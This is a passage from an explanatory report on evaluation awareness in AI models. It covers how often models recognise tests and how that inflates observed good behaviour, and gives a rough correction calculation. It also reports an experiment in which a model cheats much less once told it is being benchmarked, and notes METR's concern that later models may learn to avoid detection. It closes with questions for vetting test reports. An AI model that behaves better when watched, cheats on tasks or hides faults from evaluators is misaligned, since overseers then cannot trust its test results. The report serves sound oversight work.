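A model that detects that it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the share of cases in which a model mentioned in its reasoning that it was being evaluated rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent during an experimental training run.

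Anthropic has since used models' internal signals to measure how often they recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, collects the results. They show the share of records from Anthropic's behaviour tests in which the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice.

| Model | Share of test records |
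|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32 percent |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35 percent |
| Opus 5.5 | 36 percent |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43 percent |

These figures aren't comparable with the 20.6 percent, which counts only what a model wrote, but they show that test recognition affects a large part of the evidence on how current models behave. Exame's *Anthropic lança Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Anthropic admitted at the launch of Opus 5.5 that the model's frequent suspicion of being tested makes its behaviour in real situations harder to predict.

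cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much recognition changes a model's behaviour. A rough calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a model recognises a share a of the test scenarios and behaves perfectly in all of those. In the rest, it misbehaves at its real rate r. The testers will then observe a rate of

(1 − a) × r

If Opus 5.5 recognised 36 percent of its tests and always behaved perfectly in those, its real rate of bad behaviour would be 1/0.64, or about 1.6 times the observed one. Even if Opus 5 never changed its behaviour when it recognised a test, Anthropic's 85 percent improvement would shrink only slightly, to 1 − 0.15/0.64, or about 77 percent.

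The calculation assumes that the 36 percent also holds for these scenarios, and that the model is no more likely to recognise a scenario as a test when it offers an easy opportunity to cheat. The second assumption is doubtful, because such an opportunity is a clue that the scenario is a test. If the model recognised every scenario in which it would otherwise misbehave, the test would find no misbehaviour, whatever the real rate.

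A small experiment suggests that some models change their behaviour much more than others when told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, then added a line at the start of the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark that measures agents' behaviour. With that line, Fable 5.1's cheating rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent, while Fable 5.2's fell from 34 to 7 percent. peralice calls the result tentative because the work took only a couple of days and this comparison used a single, very artificial task. If the result holds more widely, a low cheating rate for Fable 5.2 will be weaker evidence of good behaviour than the same rate for Fable 5.1.

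METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI caught it, since this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. A later model with far fewer visible faults could worry METR more, because it might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks an ordinary pre-launch test can't settle whether it has, because such a test doesn't give evaluators deep access to the company's internal systems.

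Researchers disagree about how bad the situation already is. Dan Selsam of OpenAI wrote that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models when the models believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR there is "pretty strong evidence" that current systems don't cheat to pursue any goal beyond their task. Both can be right, since Mallen is describing today's models and Selsam is worried about whether anyone will be able to judge their successors the same way.

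Developers could make their reports more useful by giving separate misbehaviour rates for the scenarios that a model recognised as tests and those it did not. Evaluators with white-box access could also suppress the internal signals associated with this recognition and repeat the test. If the rate then rises sharply, the original figure was too low, although altering a model's internals can also change its behaviour in other ways.

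### Questions to put to any report

The hospital with the discharge-letter assistant could send these questions to its supplier and also answer them about its own test. A supplier may have good reasons to keep some details confidential, but it can usually name someone outside the company who has seen them.

1. What exact claim did the test try to refute, and what result would have refuted it?
2. How large an effect or failure rate could the test have missed?
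3. How did the testers count crashes, cheating and partial answers?
4. Which checkpoint and safeguards did they test, and who outside the company can confirm it?
5. Who had seen the questions beforehand, and could the model look up the answers during the test?
6. How many other versions, settings or studies did the team try, and has any outsider seen the full list?
7. What changed between the test and the launch?
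8. Which findings did outsiders reach with their own tests, and which did they not examine?
9. How long did the outsiders have, and could the developer edit or block what they wrote?
10. How often did the model recognise that it was in a test, and how differently did it behave when it did?
11. What would make these results out of date, and who is watching for it?
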